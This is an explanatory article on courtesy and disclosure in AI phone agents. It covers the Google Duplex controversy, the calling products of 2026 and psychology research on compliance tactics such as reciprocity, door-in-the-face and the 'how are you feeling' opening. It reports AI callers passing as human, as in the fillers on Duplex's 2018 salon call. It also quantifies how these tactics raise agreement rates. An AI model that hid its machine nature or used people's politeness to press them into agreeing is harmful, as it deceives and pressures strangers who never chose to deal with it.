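# How AI voice agents should handle courtesy and reciprocity when they call or chat with strangers

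## What are AI voice agents, and which courtesies does a phone call depend on?

An AI voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation, usually by phone, to complete a task for someone. Companies use them to sell loans, collect debts, run surveys and answer customer lines. Since the autumn of 2026, ordinary people in the United States have also been able to have one phone a business for them. The person at the other end usually didn't choose to talk to a machine and treats the call like any other. They let the caller finish, soften a refusal, feel they should return a favour, and find it awkward to hang up.

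Those habits raise two questions about how an agent should behave. Should it say that it is a machine, either at the start of the conversation (up-front disclosure) or when the person asks (disclosure on request)? And may it use the person's courtesy to get them to agree to something? The answers depend on how the software works, who sent it, and which courtesies people already expect of each other on a phone call.

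### How a voice agent works

A common design chains three programs. Speech recognition turns the sound on the line into text. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, takes that text and the conversation so far and writes a reply. Speech synthesis turns the reply into a voice. Suppose a restaurant host says seven o'clock is full but a table is free at 8:15. The language model receives those words as text, along with the details of the errand and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the business running the agent. The host never sees the system prompt. If the errand allows for a later table, the model writes an acceptance, and the host hears it a moment later.

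The pause before an agent replies has to be short, because people leave very little silence between turns, and two seconds of silence on the phone sounds like a dropped line or a reluctant answer. So engineers overlap the stages of processing. Speech recognition runs while the person is still talking, and the agent starts speaking its reply before the model has finished writing it.

Converting speech to text also loses tone and hesitation, so a cheerful "fine" and a weary "fine" reach the language model as the same word. An alternative design uses one model that takes in and produces sound, which preserves these cues and lets some systems listen while they speak. However, this makes the agent harder to supervise, since there may be no finished written reply to check before it speaks.

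A voice agent has to tell whether the other person has finished speaking, which people do without noticing. AI Rudder, a Singapore company that reports a total of more than 80 billion AI calls, sells a product called CALL-E that makes calls for other companies' AI agents. In the press release, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), chief executive Teng Ren describes an agent calling a restaurant to move a booking. The host says "mm-hmm" to agree, and the agent stops mid-sentence as though she had asked something. Then she says "Tuesday at…" and goes to check, and the agent accepts Tuesday before she has given a time. AI Rudder's solution is a separate model that distinguishes real interruptions from sounds that only show the person is listening.

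Ren says the clumsiness matters because the host then "knows she's talking to AI and hangs up". Ren sells smoother calls and so has an interest in saying this, but the remark makes the commercial incentive clear. Better timing makes the call easier for the host, but also makes the machine harder to spot.

A voice agent would function perfectly well without manners, speaking in a flat voice and making no small talk. If it uses a filler (a sound such as "um" that marks hesitation or attention) or apologises for ringing at a busy time, somebody trained it to, wrote that into the system prompt, or left in a habit it picked up from recordings of human talk.

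### Who is involved, and who called whom

The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to use and writes its instructions. The principal is the person or company the agent acts for, and the person called is the human at the other end, who did not set the agent up. One company can fill several of these roles. When Google's assistant Gemini phones a garage, Google is both developer and deployer, and the principal is the user whose car needs a service.

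Several parties can also share these roles. Bland's *Meta Muse*, a guide from a voice platform, explains how to give Meta's personal agent Muse its own phone number so that it can call and text for its user. Such a call involves Meta's agent, Bland's phone service and the user's wishes, so a host who disliked the conversation would have some trouble knowing where to complain.

AI voice agents make outbound calls and answer inbound ones. On an outbound call, the agent's side chose the time and subject, and the person who picks up has to work out who is speaking and why. On an inbound call, the human chose both and has a reason to stay on the line, so the only surprise is that a machine answered. The term "person called" fits this human badly because they dialled, but they are in the same position in that somebody else set up the agent. Text chat has the same split. The Business Agent that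 Meta advertises on WhatsApp Business replies to customers who message a company, asks for their details and aims "to drive sales".

AI agents can both make and answer a shop's calls. Rosenberg (2026), in *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*, warns Chicago shop owners that customers' AI assistants will soon be calling them, and offers to sell them an AI receptionist to answer, at $99 to set up and from $49 a month. If a shop buys one, some of its calls will have no human on them. Courtesy is much less of an issue on those calls than on calls with a person at one end, which are harder to handle.

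Call A is an errand in which a woman asks her personal agent to book a table for four on Saturday. The agent calls the restaurant, and the host answers in the middle of service. The stakes are low and both sides want roughly the same thing, a filled table, but the host gives up working time for the call while the agent gives up nothing comparable.

In call B, a lender's agent phones a customer who has nearly paid off a loan and offers a renewal, which is a new loan that replaces the old one. The customer did not ask for the call. The lender is both deployer and principal, and its agent may be able to see the customer's repayment history. A sale that benefits the lender may leave the customer worse off.

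In Call C, a customer phones a company about a wrong bill and an agent answers. The customer chose to call and can hang up, but doing so would leave the problem unresolved.

### The calling products of late 2026

Calls like B and C have been a business product for some time. Call A became a mass consumer product within about ten weeks.

Google's version began in September as an experiment for owners of its Pixel 11 phone. According to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026), Gemini identifies itself as an AI, waits on hold, shows the user a live transcript and lets the user take over at any point. On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Gemini's task mode, in which the assistant carries out errands, was free in six countries. The calls work only in the United States, and *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*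 (Rijo, 2026) lists five states where they are unavailable: Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. The number of potential callers is still very large, since Rijo puts the app's audience at more than a billion people a month.

Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app, gave the example of booking a car service. In his account, as reported in Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini called the two nearest dealerships at the same time, waited on hold and had an appointment in the calendar in under five minutes. It told the dealerships "right away" that it was an AI. Faisal's *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (2026) adds that the person answering hears that an automated system is calling from Google. A business can opt out through its Google profile or by telling the agent to stop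 during the call.

The software descends from Duplex, the 2018 system whose first demonstration set off the dispute over disclosure. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* describes Duplex as now part of the task mode. Duplex used to need a separately trained dialogue model for each kind of call. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 models now handle the understanding, planning and talking, so a user can describe almost any errand in plain words. An agent that improvises has a much wider range than one with a fixed script for haircuts, so it can be more persuasive, and its manners are harder to specify in advance.

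Meta launched Muse in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can negotiate for its user, for instance to lower a bill or get more for a car, and that asks for the user's approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Calling also began in September, as a limited test. On 12 November, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* that calling had been released to paying subscribers. The subscription costs $20 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*. Muse calls American businesses, including restaurants, insurers and cable companies.

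What Muse tells those businesses is less clear than in Gemini's case. The best evidence is a complaint quoted in September in KSL's *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story based on internal Meta posts. An employee who had Muse call his insurance company wrote that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". This suggests that the people Muse calls find out early that it is AI, but it doesn't show whether Muse tells them or they guess from the voice.

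Meta responded by having human contractors quietly place some of the calls, in a test it switched on for half its employees. A Meta vice president wrote that some tests with human callers had reached success rates of 95% to 98%, against an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI. After employees objected on privacy grounds, and one found that a contractor had made a racist reference on his call, she conceded that starting without proper disclosures had been "a miss" and said the company had rolled the feature back. Here the user thought a machine was calling when a person was, the reverse of the usual worry. But the difference in success rates also gives a rough idea of the commercial value of sounding human, and a company that can get the same result from a more convincing AI voice will be tempted to use one.

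Instinct, a startup whose agent has its own phone and computer, added calling in the same week of September as Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*, notes that the startup's valuation had quadrupled in about four weeks. Keverenge reports that Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, can call individuals who have consented as well as businesses, and that Anthropic's Claude can place calls through outside services.

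A person who gets a call from an AI agent would like to know more than that the caller is an AI. In *#38*, an issue of a newsletter on voice AI, Mehta (2026) describes using one of the new assistants, which the issue does not name, to call a friend. The friend did not get enough information to understand why an agent was calling. Gemini's opening line has a milder form of this gap, since it names Google although someone else wants the appointment. Most of the other safeguards that these companies advertise protect the user. For example, CALL-E asks the user to approve every call before it dials, and Muse checks before it spends the user's money. Google's opt-out is the clearest exception, because the business receiving the call controls it.

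### What people on a phone call owe each other

Sociologists described the rules of telephone conversation decades before AI voice agents existed. In a 1968 study of how calls open, Emanuel Schegloff treated the ring as a summons and the "hello" as its answer. Whoever answers takes on a small obligation to listen before knowing who is speaking. Much of the conversation that follows also comes in pairs, such as a greeting and a return greeting or a question and an answer, and people notice when the second part is missing. So when the agent in call B opens with "Hi, how are you today?", the customer is already expected to reply.

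Turn-taking is the system that decides who speaks next. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson set out its rules in 1974. A turn is made of units, such as sentences or phrases, and the speaker might change wherever a unit could end. If the current speaker has picked someone to go next, for example by asking them a question, that person should speak. If not, anyone may start, and if nobody does, the current speaker may carry on. An "mm-hmm" at such a point usually declines the turn, so an agent that stops talking when it hears one seems odd. Ending the call also takes cooperation. One side offers a pre-closing such as "okay, well", and the other normally goes along with it.

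Politeness needs a further idea, face. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), define it as "the public self-image that every member wants to claim for himself", and they split it in two. Negative face is the wish to be left free to act without imposition. Positive face is the wish to have others approve of what one wants. A request threatens the hearer's negative face, and a refusal threatens the positive face of whoever asked. Brown and Levinson put the seriousness of any such threat as a sum:

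$$W = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between the speaker $S$ and the hearer $H$, $P$ is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and $R$ is how big an imposition the act counts as in that culture. Nobody measures these in units, but in the formula they add up, and the higher the total, the more a speaker will soften the act or the more likely they are to avoid it.

It also applies to the customer in call B who wants to say no. The customer is now the speaker and the lender's agent is the hearer. They are strangers, and the lender holds the customer's debt, so the refusal is heavy, and people tend to phrase heavy refusals indirectly, as "I'd have to think about it" or "maybe next month". A considerate human caller recognises these as refusals, but an agent instructed to keep going until it gets a flat refusal will treat them as openings. Whether software has any face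 to protect is debatable, but a customer who thinks the agent is a person will protect its face anyway.

In *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), the sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued that every society has some version of a reciprocity norm, under which people should help, and not injure, those who have helped them. In everyday talk, people also feel they should return a concession, and someone who confides a little expects to hear a little back. The host in call A may look harder for a table after the agent thanks her warmly for her patience. The customer in call C may feel it would be rude to skip the survey at the end because the agent has just corrected their bill.

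Gouldner thought that how much a recipient owes for a favour depends on how badly they needed the help, the giver's resources, the motives the recipient sees behind the favour, and whether the giver was free to refuse. By these criteria, an AI agent's favours should create little obligation. An agent gives up nothing of its own when it waives a late fee in call B because its instructions allow it to, or when it stays patiently on the line for forty minutes. But a customer who believes a person took the trouble to do these things will feel they owe much more.

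## What was the objection to Google Duplex?

The public argument over whether AI voice agents should identify themselves as AI began with Google Duplex. On 8 May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recordings at the company's developer conference, one of Duplex phoning a hair salon to book an appointment and one of it phoning a restaurant about a table. The staff who answered showed no sign of knowing that the caller was software.

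Rockwell, in *Ethics of Datafication*, transcribes the opening of the salon call. Duplex asks to book a woman's haircut "for a client", hesitates with an "um", and says it is looking for something on 3 May. When the receptionist asks for a second to check, it murmurs "mm-hmm". Duplex does not claim to be human in this exchange, but it sounds like a personal assistant because it talks about a client, hesitates and murmurs while it waits, and the receptionist had no reason to think it was anything else.

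### How Duplex worked, and why it said "um"

Google published an engineering account, *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), on the day of the demonstration. The core of the system was a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before. Google trained it on anonymised phone conversations. The network sat between speech recognition and speech synthesis, where later agents have a language model, and it also received some features of the audio.

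Duplex worked only in what Leviathan and Matias called closed domains, subjects narrow enough for engineers to explore thoroughly. Many phrases in phone calls are ambiguous without context. "Ok for 4" might mean four people or four o'clock, and the clue may be several sentences back. A team can learn most of the likely misunderstandings in restaurant bookings, but not in conversation generally. For each new domain, experienced operators monitored Duplex's calls and corrected its behaviour in real time until it was good enough to work alone. After that, if it detected that it couldn't complete a booking, it signalled to a human operator, who could finish the job.

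The fillers had a technical purpose. Part of the synthesiser built speech by joining separate units of sound, and a "hmm" or "uh" helped join units that differed widely. Fillers also covered the time the system needed to process what it had heard, much as they do for people gathering their thoughts. Google's user studies found that conversations with these sounds seemed more familiar and natural, though Leviathan and Matias gave no figures.

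The engineers also adjusted how long Duplex paused before replying. People expect an instant answer after a simple "hello?", so Duplex could skip its main network and respond in under a tenth of a second, usually with a more hesitant reply. After a complex sentence, the engineers sometimes found it helpful to make Duplex wait longer than it had to. They added this delay because a person would have needed the time, which makes it harder to defend on engineering grounds than an "um" that covers real processing.

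### What the critics objected to

Critics made several complaints at once, and they are easier to judge separately, because a remedy for one may leave another untouched.

The most common complaint was that Duplex did not say it was a machine. A Scientific American column collected reactions from Twitter, including one from a user who was "genuinely bothered and disturbed" that the voice would act like a human and deceive people. Thomas King, a researcher at Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab, told the news site TechCrunch that Google appeared to have designed its experiment around whether people could tell the system from a real person. It could have tested whether Duplex was better than earlier phone systems, or as good as a human caller, without fooling anyone. King would not say that Google meant to deceive, but he thought a company could be negligent in failing to prevent deception, and he wanted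 some way for people to be told what they were speaking to.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci objected to Duplex's fillers as well as its failure to disclose that it was a bot. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2018), she accused Google of "adding 'ummm' and 'aaah' to deceive the human on the other end". On this view, a filler is a small false signal, because listeners normally take it to mean that a person is thinking. Leviathan and Matias's account partly answers this objection, because the system often was still processing when it said "um". But it doesn't explain why the sound had to be human, when a soft tone or a plain "one moment" would have covered the same gap.

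Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, went further and objected to the voice itself. "The synthetic voice of synthetic intelligence should sound synthetic," he wrote, because any successful spoofing destroys trust (quoted in Willison, 2018). Under his rule, someone who missed the opening sentence in a noisy kitchen would still know from the voice that the caller was a machine. The rule would also forbid a natural voice, which King's mechanism would allow, for an agent that had already introduced itself as a machine.

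Tufekci also called it horrifying that the room had cheered. This was a complaint about the people who build such systems, so fixing the product would not have answered it. The evidence for it is thin. *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (Bloomberg News, 2018) reports that the audience of software developers cheered, but they may have been applauding difficult engineering more than the receptionist's mistake. Still, her mistake was the proof that the system worked, so nobody could enjoy the demonstration without noticing that she had been fooled.

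Natt Garun, a journalist at The Verge, was concerned about the workers who answered Duplex's calls. *On the phone, nobody knows you're a robot* (Snell, 2018) quotes her asking, "When did human service workers become Google's to experiment on?" Snell also asked whether it was right to make dealing with software that poses as a person part of a service worker's job. Google's training method gives this complaint some support, since operators taught Duplex a new domain while it was making phone calls.

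Google could reply that a host would have had to take the same booking from a human customer. Leviathan and Matias also argued that businesses without online booking would gain customers without retraining anyone, and would get fewer calls about holiday opening hours once Duplex had asked for them and Google had put them online. These benefits are real, but they go mainly to the owner, and Garun was asking about the staff. Using an agent also removes a limit on how many restaurants a customer calls, because they no longer have to spend their own time on each call.

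### Google's defence of the fillers

Bloomberg News found that Google employees were still debating how human to make the technology. Ryan Germick, a designer on the Google Assistant, told developers the day after the demonstration that "we don't want to pretend to be a human". The Assistant already followed that rule when users asked about its past, dodging the question or saying that it was born in a meeting. Scott Huffman, an executive on the same team, was willing to have Duplex introduce itself as the Google Assistant, but he rejected an obviously robotic voice because "people will probably hang up".

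Huffman later said that Google had tried a plain digital voice. In a remark quoted in Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, he recalled "a lot of hangups" and many unfinished tasks, because people didn't deal well with how unnatural it sounded. He released no numbers, and he didn't separate two possible reasons for hanging up. A busy host may give up on stilted speech because it is tiring to follow, and fillers would then make the call easier for both sides. Or she may recognise a machine and not want to talk to one, in which case fillers keep her on the line by hiding the fact that would have made her hang up. Varying the fillers while telling everyone that the caller is an AI would separate these reasons, and researchers have since run field tests of that general kind.

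David Pogue argued in the Scientific American article that once Duplex announced itself, there was no longer any concern about deceiving the receptionist. He predicted that people would soon mind human-sounding robots no more than they mind an airline's voice menu. He was right that a filler misleads much less when the listener knows its source. His forecast looks less certain, given that a Meta employee's insurer kept hanging up on Muse.

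### What Google changed

Google promised disclosure two days after the demonstration. In a statement printed in Tom's Guide's *Leading Ethicist Says Google Duplex Will Make Us Less Human*, it called the recordings "an early technology demo" and said it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in". Google also said it had valued transparency from the beginning. Leviathan and Matias had called transparency a key part of the service, but they promised to make clear "the intent of the call", which would not tell a host that the caller was a machine. BuzzFeed News noted in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* that the company did not elaborate on how disclosure would work.

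By the summer, according to Pogue, test calls began with a script along the lines of "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client". Listeners then heard that the call was automated and, in states whose law required the notice, that Google would record it. In October, after California had passed a law on undisclosed bots, Google repeated its commitment to disclosure for the public launch. NDTV quoted its promise to tell businesses that they were "speaking to an automated system" and to let them opt out of the calls.

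The launch version also disclosed that it was automated when asked. A reporter took one of its calls at a Thai restaurant in Manhattan for Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service*. The voice asked for a reservation and said that it was an automated service from Google and would record the call. The reporter agreed to the time, then said the voice sounded a little weird and asked whether it was a human or a computer. It replied that it was an automated Google voice service calling for a client.

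Within about six months, Google had answered the complaint that Duplex didn't disclose it was automated, though it kept the fillers and the natural voice. Its response to the complaint about workers' time was mixed. Every business in the summer tests had known it was taking part. But when some Pixel phone owners got the feature in November, VentureBeat found that Duplex could call restaurants that had no agreement with Google. A restaurant that didn't want these calls had to turn them off in its Google business account. Google did limit users to one cancellation per restaurant per day, and it temporarily blocked anyone who cancelled too many bookings in a row. A host who objected to being recorded got a human operator on an unrecorded line.

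### The human callers behind Duplex

VentureBeat's reporters filmed one of these early calls from inside a San Francisco café. The caller asked to make a reservation for a client, then said, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded." They published this as Duplex's greeting, but added a correction on 26 November because the caller was one of the human operators Google used for some calls. The automated system identified itself as automated, while the operators said only that they were calling from Google. A host therefore had to notice that the word "automated" was missing to know the caller was human, and the journalists had missed this.

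The following May, The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) reported how often people were involved in the calls. Google told the newspaper that humans began about 25 percent of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15 percent of the calls the software began. These figures imply that the software handled about 64 percent of all calls alone. The reporters tested Duplex with more than a dozen restaurants and secured four bookings, and human callers made three of them. They concluded that humans still largely operated Duplex, but four bookings in one Californian town are weak evidence against Google's overall figures.

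One of those human callers rang the Lao Thai Kitchen in Albany, California, where the caller ID read "Google Assistant". He had an Irish accent, and when asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and said he wasn't. The waiter, Jimmy Tran, said the caller had sounded "perfectly human". A year of publicity about a machine that could pass for a person had made it reasonable to ask a real person for proof that he was human, and he could offer only his word. This is close to the damage Brand had predicted.

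The one fully automated booking went to a Korean restaurant nearby. Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service, and repeated the date and the size of the party when the manager, Jin Park, seemed confused. When Park asked whether there would be any children, it replied, "I'm actually booking on behalf of a client, so I'm not too sure." Park was impressed, and said it was like talking to a real person. The reporters had told the restaurants about the test beforehand, so he was not deceived. His reaction supports Huffman's view that people can enjoy a natural voice for its own sake, but one manager's response to a call he expected doesn't show how a busy stranger would react.

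Google gave courtesy as one reason for using human operators. It wanted a person on the line when it was unsure whether a restaurant took reservations, or when it suspected that the user was a spammer. Nick Fox, the executive who ran the Assistant, said that removing humans too aggressively could make the calls worse for business owners. VentureBeat reported that the operators also annotated the call transcripts Google used to train Duplex, so a host who took a booking was supplying training material whether the caller was a person or Duplex.

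### From Duplex to Gemini

Duplex spread quietly after that, becoming available across most of the United States in March 2019. Fortune (2019) listed seven states where it did not work, and Google said it wanted to respect local and state laws. The seven included all five states where Gemini still cannot place calls. During the pandemic, Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reported more than a million completed bookings. Duplex was still running in April 2024, when Android Authority's *What is Google Duplex and how do you use it?* (2024) described it as also handling general appointments and restaurant waiting times. Google Search then began using it with Gemini to ask pet groomers, car repair shops and other local firms about prices, as AI News reported in *Google's AI Can Now Call Local Businesses for You*.

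Gemini's current disclosure is fuller than anything Google used in 2018. *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026) summarises Google's support page for the September version. Gemini opens by identifying itself as an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf, gives the user's name and says that the call is being recorded. The host can therefore book under a name, whereas the salon call mentioned only an unnamed "client". Google also bars telemarketing through the feature and caps each user's daily calls, which partly addresses Garun's complaint about other people's time. If the user decides to take over during a call, Gemini tells the person called that a human is about to join before it leaves the line.

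## Why do people say yes to a polite request?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments to measure how courtesy affects whether people agree to a request, which they call compliance. One person asks another for something, and the researchers vary what happens just before the request and count how many people agree. Everyone in the experiments below was dealing with another person, so the results don't show whether people respond the same way to a computer.

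### Favours nobody asked for

Dennis Regan tested the reciprocity norm in 1971 with a soft drink. Male students judged paintings in a laboratory alongside a partner who was secretly working for Regan. During a break the partner went out, and in one group he came back with two Cokes and gave one to the student. In a second group the experimenter gave out the drinks, and a third group got nothing. Later the partner asked the student to buy raffle tickets. Students who had accepted a drink from him bought about twice as many as students who had received nothing.

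Students bought more tickets after a drink from the partner than after one from the experimenter, which suggests that the drink did more than put them in a good mood. To test whether they bought tickets because they liked the partner, Regan had each student overhear the partner being pleasant or rude on the phone beforehand. According to a student summary, *Behaviour Change* (2015), the pleasant partner sold more tickets in all three groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students seem to have repaid him because they felt they owed him something, even when they had heard him being rude.

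A favour can make people more likely to comply even when they think the giver will never know. Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999) found this in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, where they did a small favour for some of their 166 undergraduates and varied whether the students expected the giver to find out what they did next.

Daniel Howard, Charles Gengler and Ambuj Jain found something similar in 1997 with a much smaller kindness, remembering a name. A professor either greeted students by name or said he had forgotten their names, then mentioned that he had cookies for sale. When students could buy the cookies unobserved, 64% of those he greeted by name did so, compared with 25% of those whose names he said he had forgotten. When he could see whether they bought any, the figures were 92% and 50%. This study tests reciprocity less cleanly, because hearing one's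 name is also flattering and a professor has power over his students.

Field results are more modest. Armin Falk (2007) studied a charity appeal of about 10,000 letters, some of which contained postcards as a gift. One postcard raised the share of people who donated by 17%, and a set of four raised it by 75%. Most people who received a gift still gave nothing.

The reciprocity norm lets someone help first and trust that help will come back, so neighbours can lend each other ladders without a contract. Its weakness is that a giver can create a debt the recipient didn't choose and then decide how it should be repaid. Regan's Coke cost about ten cents, and each raffle ticket cost 25 cents. A caller who waives a small fee nobody had complained about, then asks for a favour "in return", is using the norm in the same way.

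### Asking for too much first

A caller with nothing to offer can still make a concession. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, the asker makes a request so large that almost everyone refuses, then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. The smaller request looks like a concession, and the other person feels they should make one too.

Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, tested whether people are more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. They approached 72 people walking across a university campus, in three groups of 24. They asked one group to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 16.7% agreed. They asked another group to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. After everyone refused, the researchers asked about the zoo trip, and 50% agreed. The last group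 heard about both jobs and could choose either, and 25% chose the zoo. This group could also compare the trip with the two-year commitment, so the contrast between the requests can't explain most of the increase from 16.7% to 50%.

Persistence alone doesn't explain it either. In a later experiment, the team asked people to take the group to a museum and then, whatever they answered, asked them to take it to the zoo instead. Only one of the 16 people who refused the museum agreed to the zoo. People were more likely to agree when the asker had first made a concession.

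The groups were small, and the jump from 16.7% to 50% is a difference of eight people, but the result has held up. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and found similarly high rates of agreement. More people again agreed to the target request after an extreme request than when they heard the target request alone or two requests of similar size. In *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they wrote that salespeople who use the technique "are using sound science to manipulate you".

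On average, the technique has less effect on what people go on to do than the famous experiment suggests. Thomas Feeley and colleagues combined decades of studies in a meta-analysis and found that it gets people to say yes but has little effect on whether they follow through, according to the University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012). The correlation with behaviour was 0.126, so the technique accounts for less than 2% (0.126 squared) of the variation in who does what they were asked to do. Many people who agree to a zoo trip to end an awkward conversation presumably never turn up. People have less chance to back out like this on a phone call where saying yes completes the sale.

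The technique depends heavily on timing. Arnie Cann, Steven Sherman and Roy Elkes tested it by telephone in 1975, on behalf of a supposed road safety group. When they asked people only to hand out 15 leaflets to friends, 62% agreed. When they first asked people to stand on the pavement counting cars for two hours, and moved to the leaflets as soon as the person refused, nearly 90% agreed. When they waited seven to ten days before calling back about the leaflets, only half agreed.

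Psychologists still disagree about why people agree to a smaller request after refusing a larger one. Miller and colleagues (1976) pointed out that in a concession, the asker gives something up and the other person has less to do. If people agree because they have less to do, reciprocity doesn't explain it. Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figgé (1997) proposed guilt instead. On their account, people feel bad about refusing a good cause, and agreeing to the smaller request is an easy way to feel better.

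Guilt explains several findings that reciprocity doesn't explain well. The effect fades within a day, although people remember real favours for years. The size of the concession makes no difference, which is odd if people are repaying it. The technique also works less well for businesses than for charities, as we would expect if few people feel guilty about refusing to buy something. But reciprocity better explains why the technique stops working when a different person makes the second request, since a guilty person should be just as willing to help somebody else. Both motives may well contribute, in proportions that vary with the request.

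Lohyd Terrier and Robert Joule (2008) found that the technique works less well with a small courtesy: fewer people agreed to the second request when the asker had said of the first that he understood they might not be able to accept. This courtesy therefore makes it easier for people to decide freely, which gives a caller who wants a sale a reason to leave it out. The technique can also backfire. Magdalena Paska (2002) asked Polish drivers to sign a petition against parking spaces for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. When she first asked drivers to collect signatures, which they all refused, only 12.5% signed.

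People who exchange real concessions can reach an agreement without a quarrel. A restaurant host who can't offer seven o'clock suggests 8:15, and the customer, who would have preferred eight, takes it. Someone using the technique imitates this by opening with a demand they never meant seriously. A lender who wants to sell a one-year loan can start by proposing a three-year loan, then offer the one-year loan, and the customer will feel that they have met halfway.

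### "How are you feeling this evening?"

Telephone fundraisers often begin by asking how the person is. The consumer researcher Daniel Howard tested this opening in 1990 by having callers for a hunger charity ask residents of Dallas, Texas, whether someone could visit to sell them cookies that would pay for meals for the needy. According to Cialdini's book *Influence*, 18% agreed when the caller went straight to the request, and 32% agreed when the caller first asked "How are you feeling this evening?" and waited for the answer. Of the 120 people who heard the question, 108 gave a usual reply, such as "Good" or "Fine".

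For a campaign of 1,000 calls, the gain is:

$$1000 \times (0.32 - 0.18) = 320 - 180 = 140$$

The question therefore produces 140 extra agreements per 1,000 calls, or about one for every seven calls. In Howard's experiment, 89% of the people who agreed to a visit bought cookies. At that rate, the extra 140 agreements would lead to about 125 more sales, and the question adds a few seconds to each call. The estimate is rough because the experiment was small. If the comparison group also had 120 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to about 250 extra agreements per 1,000 calls.

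Later experiments support a gain of this size. Kelly Aune and Michael Basil (1994) asked students for a donation to charity. Five of 51 gave when asked directly, and 13 of 51 gave when the fundraiser first asked how they were feeling. At those rates, the question would add 157 donors per 1,000 requests. Fointiat (2000), in *"Foot-in-the-Mouth" Versus "Door-in-the-Face" Requests*, found that the opening also worked face to face in France. Even more people agreed when she followed it with an excessive request and then a smaller one, so a caller can combine the two techniques.

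Howard thought that once people have said they are fine, they find it awkward to seem stingy towards those who aren't. To test whether friendliness alone was enough, he had some callers say "I hope you are feeling well this evening" and go straight on to the request. Of the people who heard this, 15% agreed, compared with 33% of those who were asked a question and answered it.

Answering the question clearly matters, but the content of the answer may not. Magda Nawrat (1997) repeated the experiment in Polish student dormitories, where complaining is more common than saying that all is well. Only 15 of the 40 students she questioned said they felt good. The question still raised the share who agreed to help a children's home from 27.5% to 62.5%, and the gloomy students were as willing as the cheerful ones. This is hard to reconcile with Howard's explanation, because people who say they feel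 bad have made no commitment to live up to.

Dolinski, Nawrat and Rudak (2001) suggested that the exchange itself makes people more likely to say yes. People usually have conversations with those they know and get speeches from strangers, so a short conversation makes a stranger seem more like an acquaintance. The researchers asked 400 students on a Polish campus for a donation. When the fundraiser first drew them into a brief exchange, on any of several subjects, 31% gave. When she delivered similar material without waiting for replies, 11% did. The team also used Howard's opening to sell incense in the street, though he had expected it to work only for good causes. Eleven of 50 women bought some after being asked his question, compared with three of 50 who were not asked.

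In the largest of these tests, reported in *I Hope I'm Not Disturbing You, Am I?*, Meineri and Guéguen (2011) asked 1,791 people by phone to answer a consumer survey. More people agreed when the caller asked whether he was disturbing them and waited for a reply than when he carried on with his script. The question gives busy people a chance to say so, but it also makes everyone else more likely to agree, so a caller can ask it out of consideration or as a tactic.

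Small talk helps strangers find out whether the other person is friendly, and whether this is a good time to talk, before either asks for anything. But a caller can ask "How are you?" with no interest in the answer and still gain goodwill. The person who replies "Fine, thanks" is unlikely to notice that this exchange has made the next request harder to refuse.

### The discomfort of saying no

A request alone puts pressure on people to agree. Refusing can make them look unkind and threaten the asker's face, and they want to protect both their own image and the asker's. Hodgins and Leibeskind (2003) trace this idea to the sociologist Erving Goffman.

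People who ask for favours tend to underestimate how likely others are to agree. In *If you need help, just ask* (Flynn and Lake, 2008), students predicted how many strangers they would have to approach to get a favour, then went out and asked. To get five people to fill in a questionnaire, they expected to ask about twenty and had to ask about ten. Across three studies with various requests, askers underestimated the chance of a yes by as much as 50%. A later study in the series suggested that this happens because askers think about how much trouble the favour will be, while the people they ask also think about how unpleasant it would be to refuse.

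The request has to be direct for this to work. When students only looked as though they needed help, or handed over a written request without speaking, they overestimated how many people would help. *Ask in Person* adds that people who email strangers for a favour overestimate their chances. A phone call falls somewhere between an email and a meeting, because the listener can't see the caller, but the caller is speaking live and waiting for an answer.

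Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, offer a kinder interpretation, that askers may underestimate how much other people enjoy helping. This must be true of some requests, since lending a phone to a stranded stranger is pleasant. But Zhao and Epley acknowledge that askers also underestimate agreement to unethical requests, such as vandalising a library book, which few people would expect to enjoy.

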